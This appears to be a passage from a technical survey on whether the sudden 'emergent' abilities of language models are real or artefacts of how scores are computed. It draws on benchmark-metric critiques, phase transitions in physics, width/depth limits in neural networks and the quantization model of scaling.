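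The same curve describes many other benchmark scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted

$$-\ln(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

to twelve benchmarks, with a separate $A$ and $\alpha$ for each. $A$ does the work of $Lk$ above, and the rise again spans $1.34/\alpha$ factors of ten. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. Fitted to runs of up to $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP, the curve predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times as much compute with an average error of two percentage points. This supports the shape of the curve more than the premises behind it, because several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and have no chain of tokens that must all be right. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs less than five points above chance,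 whose noisy scores disturbed the fit, so the result says little about the flat stretch before a rise.

### The same GPT-3 answers, scored twice

To test their account, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose suddenly with model size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved steadily, so the difference came from the scoring.

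Berti and colleagues find the new curves less smooth than the paper claims, and they question whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. A model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 is one token away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. This is a weakness of partial credit, though not a reason to return to accuracy, since exact match doesn't distinguish small numerical errors from large ones either. A model that still can't add could lower its edit distance by learning that such sums have four or five digits and that the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Its improvement would be real and gradual, but might not help much in predicting when correct sums will appear.

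The second part of the GPT-3 test concerned small models that seem to score nothing. Imagine a model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right one time in four. Its true accuracy is $0.25^5$, about 0.1%, which is a hundred times better than random digits. On a test of 200 questions, the chance that it gets every one wrong is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

A model that answers 0.1% of addition questions correctly would score zero on a 200-question test about four times out of five, the same score as a model that cannot add at all. If it got one question right, its score would be 0.5%, five times its true accuracy. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one correct answer.

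Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more problems and found that every model in the family, including the smallest, did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. They plotted this on a logarithmic vertical axis, where a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues object that such an axis hides the jump but doesn't remove it. On the same plot, accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10% in smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest.

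The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. A logarithmic axis shows that the small models were already improving, which matters to someone who wants advance warning, but the rise is just as large for someone who needs correct sums. Berti and colleagues are also right that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo compared their formula with the data by eye and didn't test the fit statistically.

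This model family also could not have shown whether the rise was smooth or sudden, because only four sizes were available: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest. With an exponent of 0.9, a smooth climb from 10% to 90% would almost fit within that gap, and a real jump could also fall there.

Larger collections of models fill such gaps, but they mix models trained in different ways. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition, although the curves did not always rise. This is good evidence that abrupt jumps are not typical of language models as a whole, but weaker evidence about any one family, because an average over families that each jump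 at a different size would also look gradual.

### A survey of metrics, and the trouble with the Brier score

If an ability really appears suddenly, it should do so under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, many of them scored in several ways. For models ordered by size, with results $y_1, y_2, \dots$, they used an existing measure of abruptness:

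$$\text{emergence score} = \pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The emergence score is high when performance changes a lot overall but very little in a typical step from one model size to the next. It is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence by this score. In a separate list that a researcher had annotated by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

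Both figures have weaknesses. According to Berti and colleagues, a case counted as emergent only if its score exceeded 100. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a score of 8.5, though most people would call that a jump. The 92% figure needs to be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. If most do, most of the jumps will appear under those metrics whatever the cause.

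Individual cases in the survey call for caution, because some of the many combinations searched will look abrupt by chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations. The paper's figure of about a million is higher than these numbers produce.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then took tasks on which LaMDA models had shown a jump in multiple-choice grade and scored them with the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

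Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, explain why that result can mislead. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always answers A with complete confidence gets a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A second model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 on every question scores $0.75^2 + 3\times0.25^2 = 0.75$. This is half the first model's score, although neither model can tell which option is right. Only a score below 0.75 would be evidence of the ability being tested.

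Du and colleagues applied this to the LaMDA plots. They had to guess how the scores were normalised, and concluded that the published values had probably been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks. The smooth decline among the smaller models would then show them becoming less confidently wrong, and the ability itself would still appear only in the largest model.

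The probability of the correct option has a similar flaw when the other options are ignored. Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.01 as the next token, because it hasn't learned that a letter should come next. A larger model gives each letter 0.2. The loss on the correct answer has dropped by $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, but accuracy is still 25%. Du and colleagues cite earlier BIG-Bench experiments that showed a similar pattern. The right and wrong options both became more probable for most of training, and their probabilities separated only near the end.

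They also compared metrics on copies of their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved throughout training. On the MMLU exam questions and a Chinese equivalent, they measured accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. All three stayed at the level expected from guessing until the training loss had fallen far enough, and then all three improved. On these tests, using a continuous metric did not remove the flat stretch before the improvement.

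### Making vision models jump

Image models were useful for trying to produce a sudden ability on purpose because researchers had not reported any in them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of photographs. The average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then defined a new metric, the share of images whose error is below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

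Two further experiments used exact match. Transformers (the type of network behind language models) classified single handwritten characters with steadily rising accuracy, but when success required getting several characters in a row right, the score stayed low and then rose sharply. A simple network for recognising handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

The autoencoder result shows that a cutoff can make a score rise over a much narrower range of scale than the $1.34/a$ factors of ten that $p^L$ gives, if most items cross the cutoff at about the same scale. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 blog post, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps a little higher with each week of training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty within a short period. Multiple-choice grade has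 such a cutoff for each question, where the probability of the right option overtakes that of the best wrong one. On a benchmark with many questions, these steps blur into a slope unless the questions are similarly difficult.

These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but they can't show that it caused any particular jump in a language model.

### Tasks that stay abrupt

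Berti and colleagues list four tasks in Wei and colleagues' data where scores still jumped under metrics that give partial credit: modular arithmetic, naming elements of the periodic table, translation from French to English, and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. But their survey also includes the periodic table task among those whose jump disappeared under smoother metrics in the original BIG-Bench study, so whether scores on that task jump probably depends on which partial-credit metric one uses.

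Researchers usually score translation with BLEU, which is based on the runs of one to four words that a translation shares with a reference. BLEU gives some partial credit, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that it is far from smooth. It takes a geometric mean over the four lengths, so a zero at any length makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word translation scores zero, because it contains no run of four words. A jump in BLEU is therefore poor evidence against their explanation that sudden jumps come from the way the score is computed.

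Later work offers cleaner cases. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token itself, both during training and across model sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not others. This is consistent with the 2023 paper, which states in its limitations section that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of those reported appear to be mirages.

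A researcher who finds a jump can rule out several simpler explanations before attributing it to the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples, and looking inside the network for a change that comes before the visible jump. Du and colleagues' objection suggests also marking, on every continuous metric, the value a model would get by guessing.

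### From the smooth metric to the one that matters

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo recommend continuous metrics for predicting how models will scale. Forecasters must still convert those predictions into the score people care about. If answers are scored by exact match and token errors are independent, a model with per-token accuracy $p$ scores $p^L$ on answers of $L$ tokens. Even in this simple case, small forecasting errors grow. A forecaster who expects 99.5% of tokens to be right will predict 61% accuracy on 100-token answers, but if the true figure is 99%, the model will achieve 37%.

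For multiple-choice tests, the smooth metric leaves out the probabilities of the wrong options, which are needed to convert it to accuracy. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.3 gets the question right if the most probable wrong option has 0.2, but wrong if it has 0.4. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in five model families. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' training compute and their scores at every step from log probability to accuracy.

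On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with scale above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the score was the correct answer's probability divided by the total for all the answer options. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The Brier score is continuous, but it didn't help because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. These results qualify the advice of the 2023 study, which Rylan Schaeffer also led, because they show that a continuous metric is not necessarily predictable. Forecasting accuracy would require forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one.

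Outside benchmarks, the conversion from loss to task success may be unknown. Many real tasks, especially reasoning, consist of steps that must all succeed, and an early mistake can ruin every later step. Windows on Theory points out that people often can't identify the steps until someone has solved the task. They might then predict a model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

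Partial credit is also of little use to the users of such a system. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Exact match is the appropriate metric for these users, and they will experience the jump it shows. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind.

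Schaeffer was more confident in Stanford HAI's article about the paper, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), where he said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The experiments don't show this. In the GPT-3 and LaMDA tests, the researchers already knew which tasks showed a jump and had the correct answers before they picked a smoother metric. In the vision experiments, they started with networks that improved smoothly and created the jumps by changing the metric. To predict a jump in advance, they would have to pick the right metric while the models were still failing and know what value of it corresponds to success.

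## When does the order in which limits are taken change the answer?

If token errors are independent, exact-match accuracy is $p^L$, where $p$ is the chance that each token is right and $L$ is the answer length. As models improve, $p$ rises, and as people set longer tasks, $L$ rises. Accuracy tends to 1 if the limit $p \to 1$ is taken first and to 0 if $L \to \infty$ is taken first, so it has no single limit unless the order is specified.

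Suppose $p$ goes to 1 first. Accuracy is then 1 at every length, and it stays 1 as the answers get longer. Suppose instead that $L$ goes to infinity first. For any $p$ below 1, accuracy falls to 0, and it stays 0 as $p$ then approaches 1:

$$\lim_{L\to\infty}\Big(\lim_{p\to 1}p^L\Big)=1 \qquad\qquad \lim_{p\to 1}\Big(\lim_{L\to\infty}p^L\Big)=0$$

Taking these two limits in different orders gives different values, so they do not commute. The values of $p$ and $L$ can also change together, with $p = 1 - c/L$, where $c$ is the average number of wrong tokens per answer. Accuracy then approaches $e^{-c}$, which can be any value between 0 and 1, depending on $c$.

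| Answer length | $p$ fixed at 0.99 | $p = 1 - 1/L$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 34.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 36.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 100% |
| without bound | 0% | 36.8% | 100% |

The middle column is the most realistic, since models and tasks both change over time. If people lengthen their tasks faster than the error per token falls, accuracy approaches zero even though each new model is more accurate than the last on any fixed task.

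For every finite $L$, $p^L$ is a smooth function of $p$, but as $L$ grows the curve approaches a step that is 0 everywhere below $p = 1$ and 1 at $p = 1$. This convergence is pointwise, meaning that accuracy gets as close as you like to its limit at each fixed $p$, but the length this takes depends on $p$. Accuracy drops below 1% by 44 tokens at $p = 0.9$, but only after about 4,600 at $p = 0.999$. Uniform convergence would require a single length that works for every $p$, and none exists because at any length some $p$ close to 1 still gives an accuracy of 50%. If the convergence were uniform, the limiting curve could not have a step and the order of the limits would not matter.

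Whether a step appears also depends on the choice of axis. On a logarithmic compute axis, longer answers shift the rise without making it steeper, so no step appears at any finite amount of compute.

Order matters here because a higher $p$ raises accuracy while a longer answer lowers it. When increasing either quantity can only improve the result, the limit is the same however the two grow. This is true of the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. More parameters and more tokens both lower the predicted loss, which approaches $E$ whichever grows first.

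### A magnet below its critical temperature

Magnets are the classic physical example. In the Ising model, a simplified magnet, each atom on a grid points up or down, and neighbours tend to align. Heat keeps the atoms disordered above a critical temperature, but below it most of them align and the magnet acts roughly like a single block pointing up or down, with magnetisation $m$ per atom. An external field $h$ makes "up" more likely.

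Treat the block as having only these two states. For $N$ atoms at temperature $T$, in suitable units, the average magnetisation per atom is

$$M = m\tanh\left(\frac{Nmh}{T}\right)$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that equals 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values. If someone removes the field first, $M$ is 0 for every finite $N$, and it remains 0 however large the magnet becomes. If the magnet becomes infinite first, even the weakest field gives $M = m$, and this magnetisation remains when the field is then removed. If the field shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, the result lies in between, just as it did for $p = 1 - c/L$.

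The same field magnetises a larger magnet more strongly. With $m$ and $T$ both equal to 1 and a field of 0.001, the formula gives a magnetisation of 0.01 for ten atoms, 0.76 for a thousand and almost exactly 1 for a million.

Real magnets are finite, yet they stay magnetised without a field. Their magnetisation averages to zero only if the observer waits long enough for heat to flip the whole block many times in each direction, and for a large magnet that wait is extremely long. Observation time is therefore a third quantity whose limit can change the answer, depending on when it is taken.

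No finite magnet can have a true jump, for reasons that Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, set out. Physicists obtain the properties of a magnet from its partition function, a sum over all its possible states:

$$Z = \sum_{s} e^{-E(s)/T}$$

$E(s)$ is the energy of state $s$. The free energy is $-T\ln Z$, and its rate of change with the field gives the magnetisation. A phase transition, such as melting or the onset of magnetism, corresponds to a break in the free energy or in one of its derivatives. But if a model like this one has finitely many atoms, $Z$ is a finite sum of smooth positive terms, so its logarithm is smooth too. To get a break, physicists take the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of atoms and the volume both go to infinity at fixed density.

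The finite sums nevertheless contain signs of the coming break. Lee–Yang theory, which Butterfield and Bouatta use as their main example, treats a control variable such as the field as a complex number and looks for values at which $Z$ is zero. For a finite system these zeros lie away from the real values that an experimenter could set. A transition can occur only at a real value that the zeros approach as the system grows. For the two-state block, $Z$ is $2\cosh(Nmh/T)$, and its nearest zeros are at

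$$h = \pm\, i\,\frac{\pi T}{2Nm}$$

Ten times as many atoms bring them ten times closer to $h = 0$, which is exactly where the infinite magnet jumps.

Butterfield and Bouatta accept the argument that a phase transition needs the infinite limit, but concede that it isn't a rigorous theorem. Some physicists have developed accounts of phase transitions that don't use the limit. In 1937 the question was still unsettled enough that the physicist Hendrik Kramers put it to a vote at a meeting.

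### Locating a threshold from finite sizes

Physicists can often find where an infinite system would jump by measuring several finite ones. To see how, suppose a committee decides by majority vote and each member is independently right with probability $q$.

| Members | $q = 0.45$ | $q = 0.50$ | $q = 0.55$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 36.7% | 50% | 63.3% |
| 101 | 15.6% | 50% | 84.4% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
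| without bound | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The committee's accuracy is a smooth function of $q$ at every finite size and has a jump only when the committee is infinite. But the curves for 11 and 101 members already cross at $q = 0.5$, so measuring those two is enough to predict where the jump would be. Accuracy for $N$ members depends almost entirely on $(q - 0.5)\sqrt{N}$, so the curves for all sizes nearly coincide when plotted against it.

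Finite-size scaling applies the same idea to physical transitions. Near the critical temperature $T_c$ of a magnet, the typical size of a patch of aligned atoms grows as $|T - T_c|^{-\nu}$, where $\nu$ is called a critical exponent. In a finite sample, the patches can't grow larger than the sample itself, so the transition becomes rounded over a range of temperatures proportional to $\ell^{-1/\nu}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the sample's side. Many measured quantities $X$ then follow

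$$X_\ell(T) = \ell^{\kappa}\, f\big((T - T_c)\,\ell^{1/\nu}\big)$$

The function $f$ is the same for every size, and $\kappa$ is another exponent that depends on the quantity measured. If $\kappa = 0$, the curves for all sizes cross at $T_c$, as they do for the committee. For the two-dimensional Ising magnet, $\nu = 1$, so doubling the side length halves the width of the rounded region.

The transition also shifts in a finite sample. A peak or midpoint usually appears at $T_c + b\,\ell^{-1/\nu}$, for some constant $b$, instead of at $T_c$. Suppose samples with sides of 10, 20 and 40 have midpoints at 0.700, 0.650 and 0.625. The shift halves each time the side doubles, which implies $\nu = 1$ and a threshold of 0.600, although no sample had its midpoint there.

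The method is sensitive to error. Its estimate of the threshold would be 0.200 if the last midpoint were 0.605, and 0.644 if the midpoint were 0.645. Three sizes are just enough to determine the three unknowns, so no data remain to test the formula. The same difficulty makes the floor of a loss curve so uncertain, and more sizes or an independently known exponent would help in both cases.

Physicists often have that independent exponent. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) explains that critical transitions fall into universality classes, whose members share the same exponents. A few properties, especially the system's dimension and symmetry, determine the class, so an exponent from one material can apply to a very different one. The abilities of language models have no established counterpart to these classes.

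Even a long and regular series of measurements can lead to the wrong limit if only some of the relevant quantities grow. Lavis and colleagues discuss magnets that are infinite in some directions but not in others, where only the infinite directions count towards the dimension that governs critical behaviour. A strip ten atoms wide and infinitely long therefore behaves like a one-dimensional magnet, and the one-dimensional Ising model has no transition above absolute zero. An experimenter who measured ever longer strips of that width would see the results converge and wrongly conclude that a large square sheet has no transition either. Testing language models with ever more parameters but the same training text could mislead in a similar way.

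### Does emergence need the infinite limit?

Leo Kadanoff, a physicist who worked on phase transitions, summed up the role of the infinite limit as "more is the same; infinitely more is different". Philosophers disagree about what the examples above imply for emergence. Some hold that truly new behaviour exists only in the infinite limit, and a few regard that limit as physically real, even though every magnet has a finite number of atoms.

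In *Less is Different*, the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield (2011) defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with the behaviour of a system's parts, or of smaller systems in the same series. In the infinite limit, one can deduce emergence in a strong sense, such as a true jump. A weaker kind, such as a very steep but smooth rise, already appears before the limit, and Butterfield argues that only this weaker kind is physically real. He treats the infinite system as a useful mathematical description of large finite ones.

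Butterfield also denies that a discontinuity at the limit is enough for emergence. One of his counterexamples concerns fractals. If you cut the middle third out of a line, then out of each remaining piece, and so on, every finite stage is made of line segments and has topological dimension one, but the set that remains in the limit has topological dimension zero. He sees no emergent behaviour in such cases.

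Lavis and colleagues also think that real systems are finite. They say a large system has an incipient singularity, the beginnings of a jump, if its behaviour is in practice indistinguishable from a true singularity. To test for this, they compare increasingly large systems and check that their properties converge towards those of the infinite system.

These views have different consequences for someone who has measured only finite models. If strict emergence requires the limit, no set of finite models can show it, and calling an ability emergent in this sense depends on a theory of the infinite system. If Butterfield is right, a forecaster can set the limit aside and ask at what finite size the steep rise appears. That size could still be far beyond the largest model measured, so the absence of a rise so far proves little. The test proposed by Lavis and colleagues requires measurements at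 a series of sizes, because one very large model that suddenly succeeds cannot show that the rise gets steeper with size.

The finite accounts seem more useful for forecasting, because every model anyone trains will be finite, and people care whether it can do a task, not whether its curve is mathematically smooth. Butterfield adds that each of his examples becomes badly unrealistic at some very large but finite size, for reasons unrelated to emergence, and that the weaker behaviour appears long before then. Practical limits on training compute similarly restrict the size of language models.

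Knowing the limit can also be of little help if systems approach it slowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* separates the value at the limit from the speed of approach, and proposes that a finite model inherits an ability only once its remaining error is smaller than the margin the task allows. If each member of the committee is right 50.1% of the time, the infinite committee is always right, but a finite one needs about 1.35 million members to be right 99% of the time.

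### Width and depth in neural networks

For neural networks, the best-studied pair of limits is width (the number of units in each layer) and depth (the number of layers). A developer can make a network larger by increasing either, and a theory of infinitely wide networks is relevant to real ones only if the network's shape doesn't change the answer too much.

The order changes the answer for a plain network, in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, review this case before training, when the weights are still random. The value of a unit in the last layer follows a normal distribution if width goes to infinity before depth, but not if both grow in a fixed ratio. In simulations of networks with 500 layers, the distribution was almost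 normal at a width of 10,000, but at a width of 500 it had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values.

The reason is that small random errors build up across layers. In a network with $n$ units per layer, each layer shifts the size of the signal from its infinite-width value by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. These shifts are nearly independent, so over $d$ layers they add up to about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.22 for the wider of the two simulated shapes and 1 for the narrower. This total error vanishes if the width becomes infinite first, but stays constant if depth and width grow in proportion.

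Residual networks, which include transformers, avoid much of this. Each layer adds a correction to a running total instead of replacing it. Hayou and Yang multiply every correction by $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d is the depth, and prove that, at initialisation, the distribution of the units and the similarity between the network's responses to two inputs approach the same limits however depth and the width $n$ grow. The error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{d}$.

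The factor $1/\sqrt{d}$ keeps the total from exploding. With it, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by $1 + 1/(2d)$, so the whole network multiplies it by

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{2d}\right)^{d} \to \sqrt{e} \approx 1.649$$

Five layers already give 1.61. Without the factor, each layer would multiply the variance by 1.5, so fifty layers would multiply it by more than 600 million.

*Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, 2023) extends the result on similarity to many other choices of factor, including ones that differ between layers. The signal stays bounded only if the sum of the squared factors is bounded. Factors much smaller than $1/\sqrt{d}$ also make the limits commute, but this case is uninteresting because, if every factor is $1/d$, for example, the hidden layers contribute nothing to the limiting similarity. Small changes in the architecture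 can make the order matter again. In one variant, each layer also shrinks the running total by a constant factor, so the contributions of earlier layers fade exponentially and the network behaves more like a plain one. Hayou cites a similar result for a version of the transformer.

The limits of infinite width and infinite depth can commute in a weak or a strong sense. Weak commutativity requires only that taking the width limit first gives the same result as taking the depth limit first. Strong commutativity requires the same result however width and depth grow to infinity, including when they grow together. The strong form is the useful one for developers, who never make one dimension vastly larger than the other. If it holds, a good way of setting the initial weights at one network shape remains good at another, as long as both dimensions are large.

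The analysis so far doesn't cover training. The layers are independent of one another at initialisation, but the first training step makes each layer's weights depend on all the others. Zhang and Hayou proved a version of the result for trained networks in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (October 2026). After any fixed number of training steps, the network's output for a given input approaches the same value however width and depth go to infinity, with an error of at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{d}$.

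The theorem has several restrictions:

- The network is linear. It has no nonlinear functions between its layers, so its output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, which is far too simple for language.
- The corrections carry the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the initial weights follow a particular scaling rule for width.
- The number of training steps stays fixed while the network grows. The constant in the error bound can depend on that number, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer.
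- Training uses gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update.

Without clipping, the limits commute only in the weaker sense that a very large network's output is close to the limit with high probability. After a single step, at any fixed width, the average squared output still goes to infinity as depth grows, because extremely rare initialisations produce enormous values. A random variable that equals $k$ with probability $1/k$ and 0 otherwise behaves the same way. As $k$ grows, it is almost certainly 0, but its average square is $k$. A developer who trained three copies of each model, as on most rungs of the Delphi ladder, would almost certainly see only the typical behaviour.

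Beyond the theorem, Zhang and Hayou trained networks of five different proportions, from twice as deep as wide to twenty times as wide as deep, on an artificial regression task and a physics classification benchmark. The outputs differed between proportions at small sizes but converged as the networks grew. The same happened with five common nonlinear functions, though those tests ran for only ten training steps, with the smaller of width and depth no larger than 256. This is encouraging evidence for nonlinear networks, but it isn't a proof, and it concerns the individual outputs of small networks rather than their success at a task.

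### Model size, test size and data

Benchmarks have a practical version of the same problem, in which the two quantities are the scale of the model and the resolution of the test. As the GPT-3 arithmetic problems showed, a small test can miss a weak ability. If a model answers a fraction $A$ of questions correctly, its chance of getting at least one of $Q$ questions right is

$$1-(1-A)^{Q}$$

For a fixed model with $A$ above zero, this chance goes to 1 as the test grows without bound. For a fixed test, it goes to 0 as models get smaller and $A$ falls towards zero. If $Q$ grows as $c/A$ while $A$ falls towards zero, the chance approaches $1 - e^{-c}$.

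*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that language models usually give every token a probability above zero, although the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. On a test of unlimited size, nearly every model would therefore have nearly every ability to some tiny degree. The 2022 definition of an emergent ability as one absent in smaller models makes sense only if the test is limited in size or a model must reach a minimum score to count as having the ability.

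A bigger test lowers the apparent threshold less than one might expect. Suppose that, in the earlier formula for exact match, the error per token is inversely proportional to the square root of compute, and that an ability becomes visible when the model would get one question right on average. Increasing the test from 200 questions to 20,000 then makes the ability visible with about 3.5 times less compute. This gives useful advance warning, but the rise still comes late.

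The limits for model size and training data can also conflict. In Bryant and Liu's formula, which allows for overfitting, an infinitely large model trained on a fixed amount of text has the same loss as an untrained one. If the text and training become unlimited first and the model grows afterwards, the loss approaches the floor $E$. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that stronger weight decay could remove this conflict.

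Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, describe performance as a function of data, model size and training steps, and define emergent intelligence as the existence of a limit when all three go to infinity. Their theory depends on the assumption that the limits can be taken one after another without changing the result. They justify this by arguing that the model's excess error never rises as any of the three quantities increases. If so, the order makes no difference, but the condition fails when a model overfits. They also keep width finite while depth goes to infinity, which is only one of the possible ways to take model size to infinity. Because their definition requires only that a limit exist, a family of models whose performance settled at the level of guessing would qualify as emergent.

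The results on $p^L$ and on width and depth are theorems, each with its own assumptions, but comparisons between language-model abilities and phase transitions are analogies. Nobody has established a thermodynamic limit for any such ability. To do so, a researcher would have to specify what stays fixed as the model grows, as physicists do with density. This might be the ratio of tokens to parameters, the proportions of the network and the length of the task. The researcher would then have to show that performance converges under that rule and that the limiting curve has a jump. The finite-size scaling formula can still be fitted to benchmark scores without such a limit, but the fitted threshold and exponent then only summarise the curves. Butterfield and Bouatta note that even in physics, most systems do not have a well-defined thermodynamic limit.

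## Are some jumps real changes in what the model has learned?

Some jumps remain even when researchers give partial credit, and these might mean that a larger model has learned something the smaller ones lack entirely. Evidence for this could be a jump that appears under every reasonable metric, including continuous ones, or a change inside the network, such as a new mechanism, at the same scale as the jump.

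Both kinds of evidence are hard to get. Nobody can try every metric, and a continuous metric can improve for reasons unrelated to the task, as the Brier score does when a model becomes less overconfident. Evidence from inside the network is more direct, but researchers have to know what to look for. A smooth training loss doesn't show that learning is gradual, because loss could fall smoothly even if a model learned everything in jumps.

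### How a smooth loss can hide abrupt learning

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be a single fact, or a procedure such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A model has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The $k$-th most common skill matters for a fraction $p_k$ of tokens:

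$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{\zeta(a+1)}$$

Here $a$ is a positive constant, and $\zeta(a+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(a+1)}$ over all $k$, which makes the fractions add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and a model without that skill loses an extra $\Delta$ nats on the token. After $n$ skills, the loss above the floor is

$$L_n - L_\infty = \Delta\sum_{k>n}p_k \approx \frac{\Delta}{\zeta(a+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(a+1)}\,dk$$

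$$\phantom{L_n - L_\infty} = \frac{\Delta}{a\,\zeta(a+1)}\,n^{-a}$$

If $a = 1$ and $\Delta$ is 1 nat, the remaining loss is about $0.61/n$, or 0.061 nats after the model has learned ten skills and 0.0061 after a hundred. Michaud and colleagues measured a much smaller exponent, 0.083, in real language models. At that value, 0.30 nats would remain after a million skills, and the next skill would matter for only one token in 40 million. Learning it would lower the average loss by about 0.000000025 nats, too little to see on a loss curve. But on a test made up only of tokens that need this skill, the loss would drop by 1 nat at once.

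Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills a model can learn then grows in proportion to its size $N$, and the loss above its floor falls as $N^{-a}$. They also assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. Rare skills need much more text, so the exponent for data is only $a/(a+1)$.

This prediction doesn't fit well. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the 2022 loss formula gives an exponent of 0.35 for parameters. The quantization model then predicts 0.26 for data, but the refit gives 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, although it predicts the one for parameters accurately.

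The model also treats parameters and data as separate limits on learning. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same idea to derive a law in which the two together determine how many skills a language model can learn.

A power law in the loss is weak evidence for separate skills with power-law frequencies, because a different assumption can also produce one. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives power laws by assuming that the barriers a network must cross during training follow an exponential distribution.

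### Looking for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first built a task in which their assumptions hold. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks appeared far more often than others, following the power law above with $a = 0.4$. As the networks got bigger or received more data, they learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but in a task that the researchers had deliberately divided into separate skills.

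The evidence from real language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of open models. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest this is because most tokens depend on many skills, but acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume that learning is gradual. They also had only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

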